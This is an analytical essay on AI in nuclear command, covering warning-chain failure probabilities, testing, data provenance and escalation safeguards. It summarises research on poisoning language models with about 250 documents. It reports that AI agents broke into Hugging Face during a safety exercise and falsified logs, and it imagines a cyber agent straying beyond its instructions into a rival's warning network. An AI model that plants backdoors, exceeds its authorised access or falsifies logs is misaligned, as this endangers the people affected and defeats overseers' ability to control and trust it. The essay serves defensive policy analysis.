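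The resulting design surrounds the parts that cause a detonation with barriers that keep out stray electricity. A switch called a strong link lets the arming signal through only if it receives a complicated pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. Another part, the weak link, fails in a fire before the barriers do, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate. Each safety subsystem needs a failure rate of only one in 1,000, which about 3,000 trials without a failure can support. If the subsystems' failures are independent, the chance that two both fail is one in a million, and the chance that three all fail is one in a billion.

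Weaver suggests applying these lessons to command and control through features that fail safe, but this would be difficult for AI in early warning. Engineers can predict that a weak link will fail before a strong link because they know the temperature at which each material melts. They have no comparable way to predict how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar hot spot. It is also less obvious which state is safe for a warning system. A weapon that fails safe is a dud, but a warning system that fails silently may miss an attack. Walske's limits also apply only to detonations caused by faulty components, so a detonation that a leader ordered because of a false warning would not breach them.

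Multiplying the failure probabilities is the most tempting part to borrow and the easiest to get wrong. Weaver stresses that it works only if the failures are independent, and that independence becomes harder to achieve as systems grow more complex.

### What a confirmed alarm is worth

State A's warning chain shows how much depends on independence. The figures here are invented. Suppose that its sensors record 10,000 launch-like events a year, and that the satellite channel, including the filter, wrongly reports an attack in one of every 100,000. This produces one false alarm every ten years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in 10,000 a year and that the channel detects 99 per cent of attacks. Real alarms then occur at a rate of about 0.0001 a year, and false ones at 0.1. When the alarm sounds, the probability that an attack is under way is

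0.000099 / (0.1 + 0.000099) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1 per cent.

The channel is right about 99.999 per cent of harmless events, and yet nearly every alarm it raises is false.

The radar is a second channel that also detects 99 per cent of attacks and repeats only one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. If its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, both channels raise the same false alarm only once in 10,000 years. Confirmed real alarms are about as rare, so about half of confirmed alarms are real.

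But the radar's software shares the filter's flawed training data. Suppose this makes the radar repeat half of the satellites' false alarms. Confirmed false alarms then occur about every 20 years, and the probability that a confirmed alarm is real drops from 50 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The radar's confirmation only about doubles the probability that an alarm is real, but leaders who trust it would think that it had increased that probability 500-fold.

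| Share of false alarms due to a common fault | Confirmed false alarms | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 10,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 5,000 years | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | One in 900 years | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | One in 100 years | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | One in 20 years | 0.2% |

Even a rare common-cause failure matters more than all the independent ones, so State A could gain more by spending its money on reducing common faults than on a better filter. A new filter that produced a tenth as many false alarms would raise the figure in the bottom row from 0.2 to about 2 per cent. Keeping the old filter and cutting the common faults from one in two to one in 100 would raise it to 8 per cent.

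Separate tests of the satellites and the radar cannot reveal any of this, because both could score very well and still fail on the same fires. Testers would have to feed the same difficult events to both channels and count how often they fail together. To show that the radar repeats fewer than one in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms, they would need about 3,000 satellite false alarms, none of them repeated by the radar. At one false alarm every ten years, real service would take 30,000 years to produce that many. The testers would have to stage them, so the result would again depend on which events they thought to include. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to train redundant algorithms on different datasets addresses the cause directly, but it also needs a joint test, because two datasets can have the same gap.

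### For and against a numerical limit

The best argument for a limit like Saltini and Pan's is that it forces people to write down their assumptions. Two officials who disagree about whether State A's warning chain is safe might argue for years about "robust redundancy". If they work through the calculation, they may find that one assumes no common faults and the other assumes that half the errors are common. They would then know what to investigate. Hellman similarly argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this family of methods can uncover routes to nuclear use that might otherwise be missed.

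A limit also applies to any technology, old or new, including whatever replaces today's AI, and it can expose problems unrelated to software. Even with fully independent channels, State A gets a confirmed false alarm every 10,000 years. To keep accidental launches below one in ten million years, its leaders could launch in response to no more than one in 1,000 such alarms. They cannot tell false alarms from real ones at the time, so they would almost always have to hold their fire, even in a real attack. On these figures, State A cannot both keep to the limit and rely on launch on warning, however well its AI performs in tests. A state that waits for the first detonations before retaliating avoids this problem.

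The main objection is that nobody knows the inputs. The yearly chance of an attack is a guess, and it changes in a crisis, when it matters most. If a crisis led State A's leaders to raise their estimate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance that an alarm from the satellites alone was real would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. There are also no good figures for how leaders respond to warnings. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, which is why US reactor regulators have kept some fixed requirements and still insist on layers of protection. Nuclear command depends on people at nearly every step, so the weakness is probably worse there.

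Estimates of the actual risk of war are correspondingly rough. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of faults that could produce it, and like an event tree it needs a probability at every branch. Hellman's preliminary analysis puts the risk of nuclear deterrence failing at about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year, which is 100 to perhaps 1,000 times the level that the 1957 criterion would allow. His estimate covers wars from any cause, so it isn't directly comparable with a limit on accidental launches. But if accidental launches accounted for only a hundredth of that risk, the risk from them would still be 50 to 500 times Saltini and Pan's figure. Hellman thinks that an in-depth assessment would need significant further research and that engineering experience is hard to transfer to deterrence.

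Very small probabilities are also hard to establish because the analysis may be wrong. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysts have missed a route to accidental launch, and that this route has a probability of one in 1,000 a year. That alone adds one in a million to the yearly risk, ten times the proposed limit. No analyst of a system as complicated as nuclear command could honestly claim to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of having missed no such route. A ministry under pressure might also meet the limit by choosing more optimistic inputs, and secrecy would make this hard to notice.

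Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They argue that trying would still be worthwhile because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees. This seems right, but it is a stronger reason to do the calculation than to set the limit. The calculation can show State A that common faults matter more than the filter's accuracy, since that ranking holds even with large errors in the inputs, but it cannot establish that State A's risk is one in ten million rather than one in ten thousand.

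Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use at all, is a more modest standard and may be easier to use. To check whether AI meets it, State A could compare its warning chain with and without the filter, using the same events and officers. Many unknowns, such as the chance of an attack, would be the same in both cases. The comparison would still miss rare failures, and a very dangerous system could pass if the filter made it slightly safer.

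### Who would run the tests

Tests like these need staff who understand missile warning, machine learning and human error, and who do not answer to the people buying the system. The US military has fewer independent testers than it did two years ago. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether the Pentagon's new weapons work. The office was told to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It had 94 people at the time, and the order allowed it 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save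 more than $300 million a year.

CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that the Pentagon also terminated all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses was doing for the office.

*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports the auditors' findings. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in one year, although some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field, and its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. GAO concluded that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. It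 identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but found no confirmed case.

These cuts are only indirectly relevant to AI in nuclear command. The reorganised office has a new section for space and strategic warfare, which might cover missile warning, but the Federation of American Scientists memo leaves the assessment of AI partly to Strategic Command. Strategic Command would then be judging software it wants to use, so a separate office with enough staff to repeat the tests would be more valuable.

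Outsiders can also see fewer of the results. In 2026 the testing office removed its annual reports from its public website, including reports that had been available for years. A defence official said the office did this because adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

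## Where would the data come from, and how could it be trusted?

The lack of recorded missile attacks makes State A's filter hard to train as well as hard to test. The only two nuclear attacks in history each involved one bomb dropped from an aircraft, long before missile-warning satellites existed. Su and colleagues report a common concern that the record of nuclear crises is also too short to train a system on. Rivals also change their missiles, decoys and plans, often in secret, which makes that record less useful.

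### Tasks with data and tasks without

The data shortage affects some tasks more than others. Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists workshop judged AI most useful where the stakes are low, success is easy to measure, real data exists and people can oversee the output. Maintenance fits this description well because armed forces have long records of which parts wore out and when, and an engineer can check a prediction by opening the casing.

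Background sensor data is also plentiful, so State A's filter can learn in detail what harmless events look like. Real launches are rarer. Every space rocket and missile test adds one, but most are single launches from known sites. If engineers gave the filter each hot spot's location as well as its brightness, it could learn to recognise test ranges instead of missiles. It would then score well on launches from those ranges but fail when a missile was launched from an operational silo.

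Judging a rival's intentions is much harder. The workshop's participants considered predicting an adversary's behaviour a risky use of AI, and thought that data for war planning should rest on verified facts, not theory. But intentions can rarely be verified. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, as possible cover for an attack, so a dataset would have no agreed label for even this much-studied crisis.

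A short record also makes false patterns easy to find. Suppose State A's analysts describe ten past crises by 1,000 yes-or-no facts each, such as whether the rival had recalled its ambassador, to predict which led to fighting. A fact as random as a coin toss has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of matching all ten outcomes. On average, about one of 1,000 such facts will match perfectly by chance, and software that searches for the best predictor will find it. With 10,000 hot spots instead of ten crises, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible.

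Su and colleagues argue that the lack of data on the consequences of a nuclear launch forces reliance on large language models. The models' training data includes plenty of text about nuclear war, but that text consists of memoirs, strategic theory, journalism and fiction. A model's fluent answer about another state's intentions may therefore hide a complete lack of data on the question.

### What simulation adds

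Simulators can fill part of the gap. Engineers can simulate an attack by 300 missiles at dawn through broken cloud, then the same attack at noon, and every example has a correct label because they specified what happens in it. They can also check much of the physics against real launches. If the simulator gives the wrong brightness for a known type of rocket, measurements from the next test launch will reveal the error.

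The script itself is much harder to check. Suppose State A's engineers assume that State B would open a war with at least 100 missiles, since a smaller attack would leave State A able to retaliate. A decision aid trained on such attacks may learn to treat three missiles as a sensor fault. This would help if three false tracks appeared, but it would be disastrous if State B launched a small strike on State A's command centres. Ten million simulated attacks would not correct the assumption, because all of them contain it, and the officers using the aid would see only a high confidence score.

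Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient. Engineers can at least find out how much a system depends on the simulator. If they permanently tag every simulated example, they can retrain the filter without a particular group of them and see how its scores change. If the scores change a lot, the engineers know which assumption to question, though they still don't know which assumption is right.

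### From the sensor to the screen

Data passes through six links on its way into a system like State A's, and faults can occur at each. The table's controls are ordinary ones from computer security and machine learning. The faults it lists are possibilities, not known incidents in a nuclear system.

| Link | Fault or attack | Control | Weakness of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A rival stages misleading events | Provenance records, which show where each item came from and who handled it | The record is genuine even if the event was staged |
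| Labelling | Analysts mark a launch as a fire | Two analysts label each item separately | Both may rely on the same earlier report |
| Storage | An insider alters examples | Access limits, and digital fingerprints that change if the file does | Someone may alter a file before it has a fingerprint |
| Training | Corrupted examples plant a hidden response | Separate validation data that the training team never handles | The validation data may not contain the trigger |
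| Updating | New data changes the system's behaviour | Monitoring for drift, and a saved earlier version | Slow changes may never set off the alarm |
| Live input | An intruder inserts false readings | One-way data links and signed sensor data | A genuine sensor can still record a staged scene |

Data can be badly misleading even when its provenance is well documented. State B knows that State A's satellites watch its missile tests, so it could test for years with an unusual engine setting and save the normal one for war. State A's recordings would be genuine, but it would train its filter on the wrong signature, and no audit of its files would reveal the deception. This is probably unlikely, because State B would have less confidence in its own missiles.

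Labels can be wrong even without enemy interference. If the filter discards a real launch, the log lists it as harmless, and retraining on that entry makes the new filter more likely to repeat the mistake. Bianco and Paul include this kind of feedback loop among the biases that poorly trained personnel may overlook. State A's officers now check 200 discards a week, which would help more with this problem than with catching missed launches, because the checks give engineers some labels that do not depend on the filter. Engineers may also drop the cases on which analysts could not agree, leaving the hard cases out of the training set.

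### How little corrupted data is enough

An attacker may need to corrupt only a little of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden trigger in language models of several sizes. About 250 corrupted documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Diluting the corrupted documents with more clean text therefore gave little protection.

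This is direct experimental evidence, but the harm tested was modest, since the trigger made the models produce gibberish. Even the largest model was small compared with leading commercial models. The experiment does not show that so few documents could plant a subtle bias in crisis advice.

How hard it is to tamper with training data depends on who can add to it. State A's engineers choose every example used to train their filter, so an attacker would need an insider or a way in through a contractor. Wehsener and colleagues consider contractors a weak point and cite the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in a supplier's software updates. An attacker targeting a model trained on the open web may only have to publish some documents and wait for the developer to collect them.

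Poisoning can work even after its victims discover it. Wehsener and colleagues describe a "liar's dividend", in which attackers benefit because poisoned data leads to paralysis or inadvertent escalation. If State A's officials found corrupted images in one archive, they might stop trusting all their archives during a crisis. State B might get some of this effect just by claiming to have corrupted them. Provenance records let engineers isolate the affected files. They also help with the proposal to return to the last trusted dataset, which requires knowing when the corruption began.

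### Drift and isolation

Monitoring for drift means comparing recent inputs with the training data and raising an alarm when they differ too much. It would probably catch a newly opened gas field, which adds many odd hot spots every week. It cannot catch a missile that State B has built but never flown, because nothing in the inputs has changed yet. An attacker could also change the inputs in steps too small to trigger the alarm.

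A one-way link is hardware that carries data in a single direction, such as an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If State A put one between its satellite ground station and the filter, a compromised filter could not send secrets back along that route. The link would not stop false data from reaching the filter. A digital signature would show that a reading came from the satellite and that nobody had altered it on the way, but it would not show whether the satellite had observed a decoy.

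Full isolation has limits as well. Wehsener and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's nuclear centrifuges even though their controls had no connection to outside networks. State A's filter needs updates, and a corrupted update can reach an isolated system in the same way as a sound one. Wehsener and colleagues therefore think it is probably best to "assume breach" and design the system as if an intruder were already inside. For State A, this could mean keeping the raw satellite images where the filter cannot change them, so that officers can check its output against them.

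### Models and software from suppliers

Private companies supply many of the parts in this chain. Saltini and colleagues describe a missile-defence radar that Raytheon delivers with software for telling warheads from other objects, and a naval data link that BAE Systems is developing. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the AI companies that have tested models with the US nuclear weapons establishment. The head of US Strategic Command has said that AI would also let allies contribute through shared datasets, but a state can inspect its own labelling office much more easily than an ally's.

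How much a military buyer can inspect depends on what the vendor hands over. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the buyer may see only its own questions and the answers. If the vendor installs a copy on a classified network, the buyer can freeze that version, repeat its tests at will and examine the model's internal numbers. The buyer cannot tell from those numbers which documents produced them. To find out, it would need the training data, which vendors often treat as a trade secret. Even with the data, nobody could read it all, since one person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 76,000 years to read ten trillion words. Software can search the text for known kinds of corruption but may miss new ones.

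Bianco and Paul think nuclear command will need several AI systems to check one another's sources and reasoning. This would help much less if two suppliers built their products on the same model, so a buyer needs to know what each product contains.

A vendor's update can invalidate what a buyer has learned from testing a model. Suppose State A's analysts use a commercial model to summarise intercepted messages, and the vendor replaces it overnight with a version that does better on public tests. The new version writes shorter summaries with fewer qualifying words, so "possibly preparing to disperse" becomes "preparing to disperse". State A did not make this change, and it has tested only the old version.

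A contract could fix the version, require notice of any change and give State A time to test the replacement. But the vendor will probably stop maintaining the old version eventually, and State A will then have to choose between software with known security flaws and software it has not finished testing.

A ministry could also acquire AI without deciding to. The Federation of American Scientists expects that as ordinary computing comes to rely on AI for basic functions, AI may become part of core nuclear command systems by default. For instance, an updated document viewer might summarise long reports automatically.

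### Disclosing generative AI

Shanahan's proposed rule would address part of this problem by requiring assessments that support nuclear options to disclose any use of generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content). US agencies are already piloting these tools for other work, and he worries that their output may reach nuclear planners without attribution.

The rule could help a leader's staff work out how many independent sources they have. Suppose State A's leader receives three reports that State B is fuelling its missiles. If each report discloses its use of AI, the staff may discover that all three rely on one model's summary of one telephone call, and they can check the recording.

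This works only if the disclosure survives copying from report to report. If three offices in turn each pass it on nine times out of ten, it reaches the leader's staff only 73 per cent of the time. Analysts cannot disclose a tool they do not know they have used, so the rule would have to cover software suppliers too. Simply labelling a report as AI-assisted would mean little once most reports carried the label. It would be more useful to record the model's version, what it did (translated, summarised or proposed options) and whether a person compared the result with the original.

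Readers might also overreact to the label. Players in Wehsener and colleagues' exercise discounted information from AI decision aids, so a leader who saw the label might dismiss a sound warning. Shanahan points out that a real crisis may leave no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence, so it would be better for staff to trace the sources before a report reaches the leader. The case for disclosure rests on reasoning like this, not on an experiment that compared decisions with and without disclosure.

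### Could an inspector check what the frameworks ask for?

The frameworks mostly identify bad data as a danger and then ask for good data, without specifying a record, a number or a test that an inspector could check. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*, on a meeting of experts from the P5 in Geneva in December 2024, counts assessing the inputs from AI decision support as part of human control. The principle is sensible, but an officer cannot assess an input without knowing where it came from.

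The last column of the table adds examples of details that would make each request easier to check.

| Source | What it asks for | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Wehsener and colleagues, from some of their players | A return to the last trusted dataset | Dated fingerprints of saved datasets, and a drill in restoring one |
| Bianco and Paul | "Data diversity" | A list of the sources that two systems share |
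| Future of Life Institute | Research into redundant algorithms trained on different datasets | A limit on shared examples, and a joint test |
| Federation of American Scientists memo | Evaluation on data relevant to actual use | The share of real examples, and a list of missing conditions |
| Su and colleagues | AI safety and security standards across the life cycle of nuclear weapons | A provenance record and new test results for every update |
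| Strategic Foresight Group | Human assessment of AI inputs | The raw evidence that officers must see beside each output |

The Future of Life Institute's proposal is the easiest to turn into a rule, since an inspector could compare two datasets item by item, but so far it is only a call for research. The Federation's request is sound but vague. State A could claim that its 10,000 test cases were relevant to actual use even if every launch among them was simulated. Saltini and Pan set no rules for data, which fits their preference for requiring results rather than features, but anyone calculating the yearly probability of accidental launch in their framework would need trustworthy data.

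Civilian law is more specific. The data rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, which Su and colleagues suggest as a model, cover where the data came from, how the provider labelled and cleaned it, what assumptions lie behind it and what is missing. The Act exempts military systems, so a defence ministry would have to choose to adopt such rules. It could keep the records secret and still let its own inspectors read them.

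## What is meant to keep an error from escalating between states?

Testing and careful data rules make errors rarer but don't eliminate them. Escalation safeguards are meant to keep an error inside one state from provoking another. Without them, a false alarm can cause reactions that seem to confirm it. When State A dispersed its bombers in response to a few industrial fires, State B began to ready its missiles. State A's satellites could then detect those preparations, and officers who doubted the first warning would have what looks like new evidence for it, even though the filter's mistake had caused the preparations.

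A false, AI-generated intelligence report may have nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the US operation against Iran (War on the Rocks, 2026). The article mentions this only in passing, so it is weak evidence of how close the two countries came to war or what stopped the error from spreading.

The proposed safeguards buy time, remove triggers or let a state explain itself. The table traces one possible error for each.

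| Safeguard | AI error | How it could escalate | Where the safeguard breaks the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower alert levels | A filter reports missiles that do not exist | The leader orders retaliation | The alarm clears before the missiles are ready to fire |
| No launch on a single warning source | The same | The leader orders retaliation before the radar could see anything | The leader has to wait for the radar |
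| No attacks on another state's NC3 | A cyber agent strays into a rival's warning network | The rival fears that a first strike is coming | The agent never enters the network |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | A navigation fault takes a robotic submarine into a rival's waters | The rival treats it as a nuclear attack | The submarine has no nuclear weapon on board |
| Hotlines and incident notices | A false alarm leads a state to disperse its bombers | The rival readies its missiles | The rival learns the reason before it responds |
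| Notice of exercises | A rival's warning software classes an exercise as preparation for war | The rival raises its alert level | The rival's officers already know about the exercise |

### Buying time

Some of the newest proposals respond to the Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, adopted it on 16 July 2026 in Rome at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, as well as meaningful human control, longer decision times, crisis communications and fail-safe reviews. It binds no government, and any state can claim that its own integration is not reckless.

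Nikita Gryazin responded 11 days later in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He takes the treaty seriously but expects negotiations to be slow, so he wants states to update tools they already have. His main aim is to give states more time to make nuclear decisions, and de-alerting does this most directly.

De-alerting means making weapons slower to fire, for instance by storing warheads apart from their missiles. Suppose State A needs two hours to make its missiles ready, and a false alarm clears after ten minutes. No order given during those ten minutes can lead to a launch. This holds even if the satellites and the radar share a fault and the leader is convinced that the attack is real, a case in which most of the safeguards inside State A would fail.

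The usual objection is that lower alert looks like weakness, and State B might conclude that it could destroy State A's missiles before they were ready. The reply is that State A can still retaliate if it has submarines that State B cannot find, so it gives up very little by keeping its other missiles on lower alert. This reply is much weaker for a state without such submarines, and it could also weaken over time. Su and colleagues warn that AI may undermine confidence in second-strike capability and push states towards launching on warning.

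De-alerting creates a harder problem when a crisis begins. If both states need two hours to ready their weapons, whichever starts first has an advantage, and its preparations look just like preparations for an attack. De-alerting then moves some of the danger from false alarms in calm periods to the first hours of a crisis. States could reduce this danger by keeping enough weapons safe from attack that neither gains much from being first. The trade seems clearly worth making for a state with secure submarines, but much less clearly so for one whose whole arsenal sits in silos at known locations.

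A state could also leave its missiles ready to fire but drop its plans to launch on warning. Rivals could not see the change, so they would be unlikely to see it as weakness, but it would not reassure them either.

A rule against launching on a single warning source adds less time for a decision but has smaller drawbacks. Radar cannot detect a missile until it has risen above the radar's horizon, so a leader who needs radar confirmation must wait several minutes after the satellites' first report. The rule protects against a satellite fault only if the radar does not share it. The rule may also be impossible to follow when leaders believe a missile is less than a minute away, as Pakistan's leaders did in May 2025.

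A rule that covers only launches would not have stopped State A from dispersing its bombers on a warning from the satellites alone. Extending the rule to bombers would keep them on the ground, where a real attack could destroy them. State A might reasonably prefer to disperse them and tell State B why.

### Keeping AI out of a rival's nuclear command

Suppose State A tells a cyber agent to map State B's air-defence network, which shares servers with State B's missile-warning system. The agent interprets its instructions too broadly and moves into the shared servers. State B's engineers find the intruder but cannot tell whether it is spying or preparing to disable the warning system before a strike. State B's leader may feel pressure to use the country's missiles before losing control of them.

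Sisson and Jiang wrote their red lines for cases like this. According to The Straits Times, Sisson points out that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into someone else's hands, and that its victim might struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Under her rule, only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems.

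Under either rule, the agent should not enter State B's warning system unless a person sends it there. But if it still enters by accident, a rule that only humans may start such attacks could make the intrusion look worse, because State B will probably assume that a person ordered it if it believes State A follows the rule. A ban on all attacks against nuclear command, like the one in the Normandy brief, would give State B more reason to suspect an accident, because State A would have promised not to order any attack.

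A total ban is harder for governments to accept. Many of the satellites and radars that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones, so armed forces would have to spare useful targets in a conventional war. States also keep the layout of their nuclear command secret, and a list of systems to avoid would double as a list of targets. They could avoid this problem by protecting whole categories, such as all missile-warning satellites, without naming individual systems.

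Su and colleagues add that AI-enabled conventional weapons could give even states without nuclear weapons a way to disrupt a rival's nuclear forces. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not cover those states. Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to set near-term goals that are easy to reach, and suggest using existing forums, including the summits on responsible military AI and the working groups of an initiative called Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. They consider states' actions as well as their capabilities. Rules about actions can be easier to check, since State B can sometimes detect an intruder in its network but can rarely inspect the software that sent it.

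A promise between governments cannot restrain an AI agent that ignores its own instructions. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Gryazin notes that the breach does not show that a language model could get into nuclear command systems, but he concludes that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough and that layered barriers must keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role. For State A, this would mean running its agent on machines with no route to State B's warning system, whatever the agent's instructions.

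### Nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft

Wehsener and colleagues list limits on uncrewed nuclear delivery systems as one agreement states could make. The entry is a single line and leaves its scope undefined. Every ballistic missile is uncrewed, and no nuclear-armed state will give up its missiles for the sake of AI safety. A workable ban would cover craft that can patrol for hours or weeks with a nuclear weapon on board, such as drones and robotic submarines. Poseidon, the nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia has been developing to cross oceans by itself, would be an obvious point of dispute.

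The argument for banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft is that a crew can catch errors. People on a bomber can notice that an order makes no sense, call their base and turn back. An uncrewed craft depends on its software and a radio link, and a fault or jamming can cut the link. If State A's robotic submarine strays into State B's waters with a nuclear weapon on board, State B has nobody on the submarine to question. A ban would not stop the submarine from straying, but State B would face a much smaller incident instead of a possible nuclear attack.

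The main argument against a ban is that a state may want such craft because it fears its other weapons would not survive a first strike. A fleet of robotic submarines could be hard to destroy and cheaper than a crewed one. Su and colleagues expect fears about second-strike capability to drive some states towards more automation, so the states most motivated to build these craft would also be the least likely to give them up. States with no plans to build them would give up almost nothing by pledging now not to. Their pledge would remove little risk today, but it would be easier to secure than an agreement to scrap the craft later.

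### From an official's remark to a treaty

Five of the scales that Wehsener and colleagues use to rank measures bear on escalation. The table gives both ends of each:

| Measure | Least effort | Most effort |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in nuclear command and delivery | An official rules out an AI version of "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement |
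| Limits on AI in contested areas | An official promises to keep AI decision aids out of a disputed territory | States agree to limit some AI systems during conflict |
| Protection against data poisoning | An official promises to work with companies on detecting attacks | States agree on security standards |
| Crisis response teams | One agency sets up a team for AI incidents | Several states let their teams talk to each other in a crisis |
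| Attribution of attacks on AI systems | An official blames an adversary | An international body investigates |

The middle of each scale includes national, bilateral and alliance-wide versions. A government could take most of the steps in the left-hand column within weeks, but they differ greatly in usefulness. An official's statement ruling out an AI "Dead Hand" reassures rivals somewhat, although a successor can withdraw it. Publicly blaming an adversary for an attack may make a crisis worse, especially if the attack turns out to have been a malfunction.

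The measures also differ in how quickly they work. Digital investigations usually take days or weeks, so an international body could settle a dispute after a crisis but could not help a leader who has half an hour to decide. Participants in the project worried about "flash wars", in which AI systems react to one another as trading programs do in a sudden stock-market crash. People may be too slow to stop such an exchange once it has started. In that case, limits agreed beforehand, such as keeping certain systems out of a disputed strait, are more useful than a hotline.

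### Telling the other side

Jiang's proposed military hotline would let one government tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. In his example, a defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack. He also says that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The hotline would therefore probably not affect the first exchange between machines, but it could still help before either government decides on a military response.

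Gryazin wants states to test their hotlines regularly, set them up where none exist, and add AI incidents and cyber disruption to their crisis procedures. He also wants them to revisit the rules on announcing exercises that involve autonomous systems or systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada exchange military information and announce major military activities in advance.

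AI gives exercise notices an additional use. Suppose State A practises with 500 drones at once, and State B's warning software was not trained on anything similar. The software may wrongly give the exercise a high threat score. If State B's officers received a notice two weeks earlier, they have reason to doubt that score. Notices also work without anyone having to make a phone call during a crisis.

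Announcing exercises also helps because, as War on the Rocks points out, departures from expected behaviour can serve as an early warning. Once both sides normally announce their exercises, an unannounced one stands out. But a state could announce an exercise to hide preparations for an attack, so State B should treat the notice as one piece of evidence and keep watching. States can also abandon such arrangements easily. Russia stopped sharing information under the Vienna Document in 2023.

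### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four people who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024. They said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The idea of a channel came back in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

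China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a separate channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

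Neither the US nor China said much about how their communication channel for AI incidents would work. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had given no starting date and had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted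 in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention military operations. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

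It is therefore unclear whether the November exchange was a separate meeting or the summit took its place. The only reported decision is the one Bessent described on television. None of these accounts gives an opening date for the incident channel or reports that anyone has used it.

Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI and, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, sets no deadline or format for the dialogue. An AI error in nuclear command would concern both this dialogue and the US–China channel, so the governments would need to decide which one handles it. One department of China's foreign ministry deals with both AI and nuclear weapons. In the United States, several agencies share responsibility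 for AI, and the official who has spoken most about the channel is the Treasury secretary.

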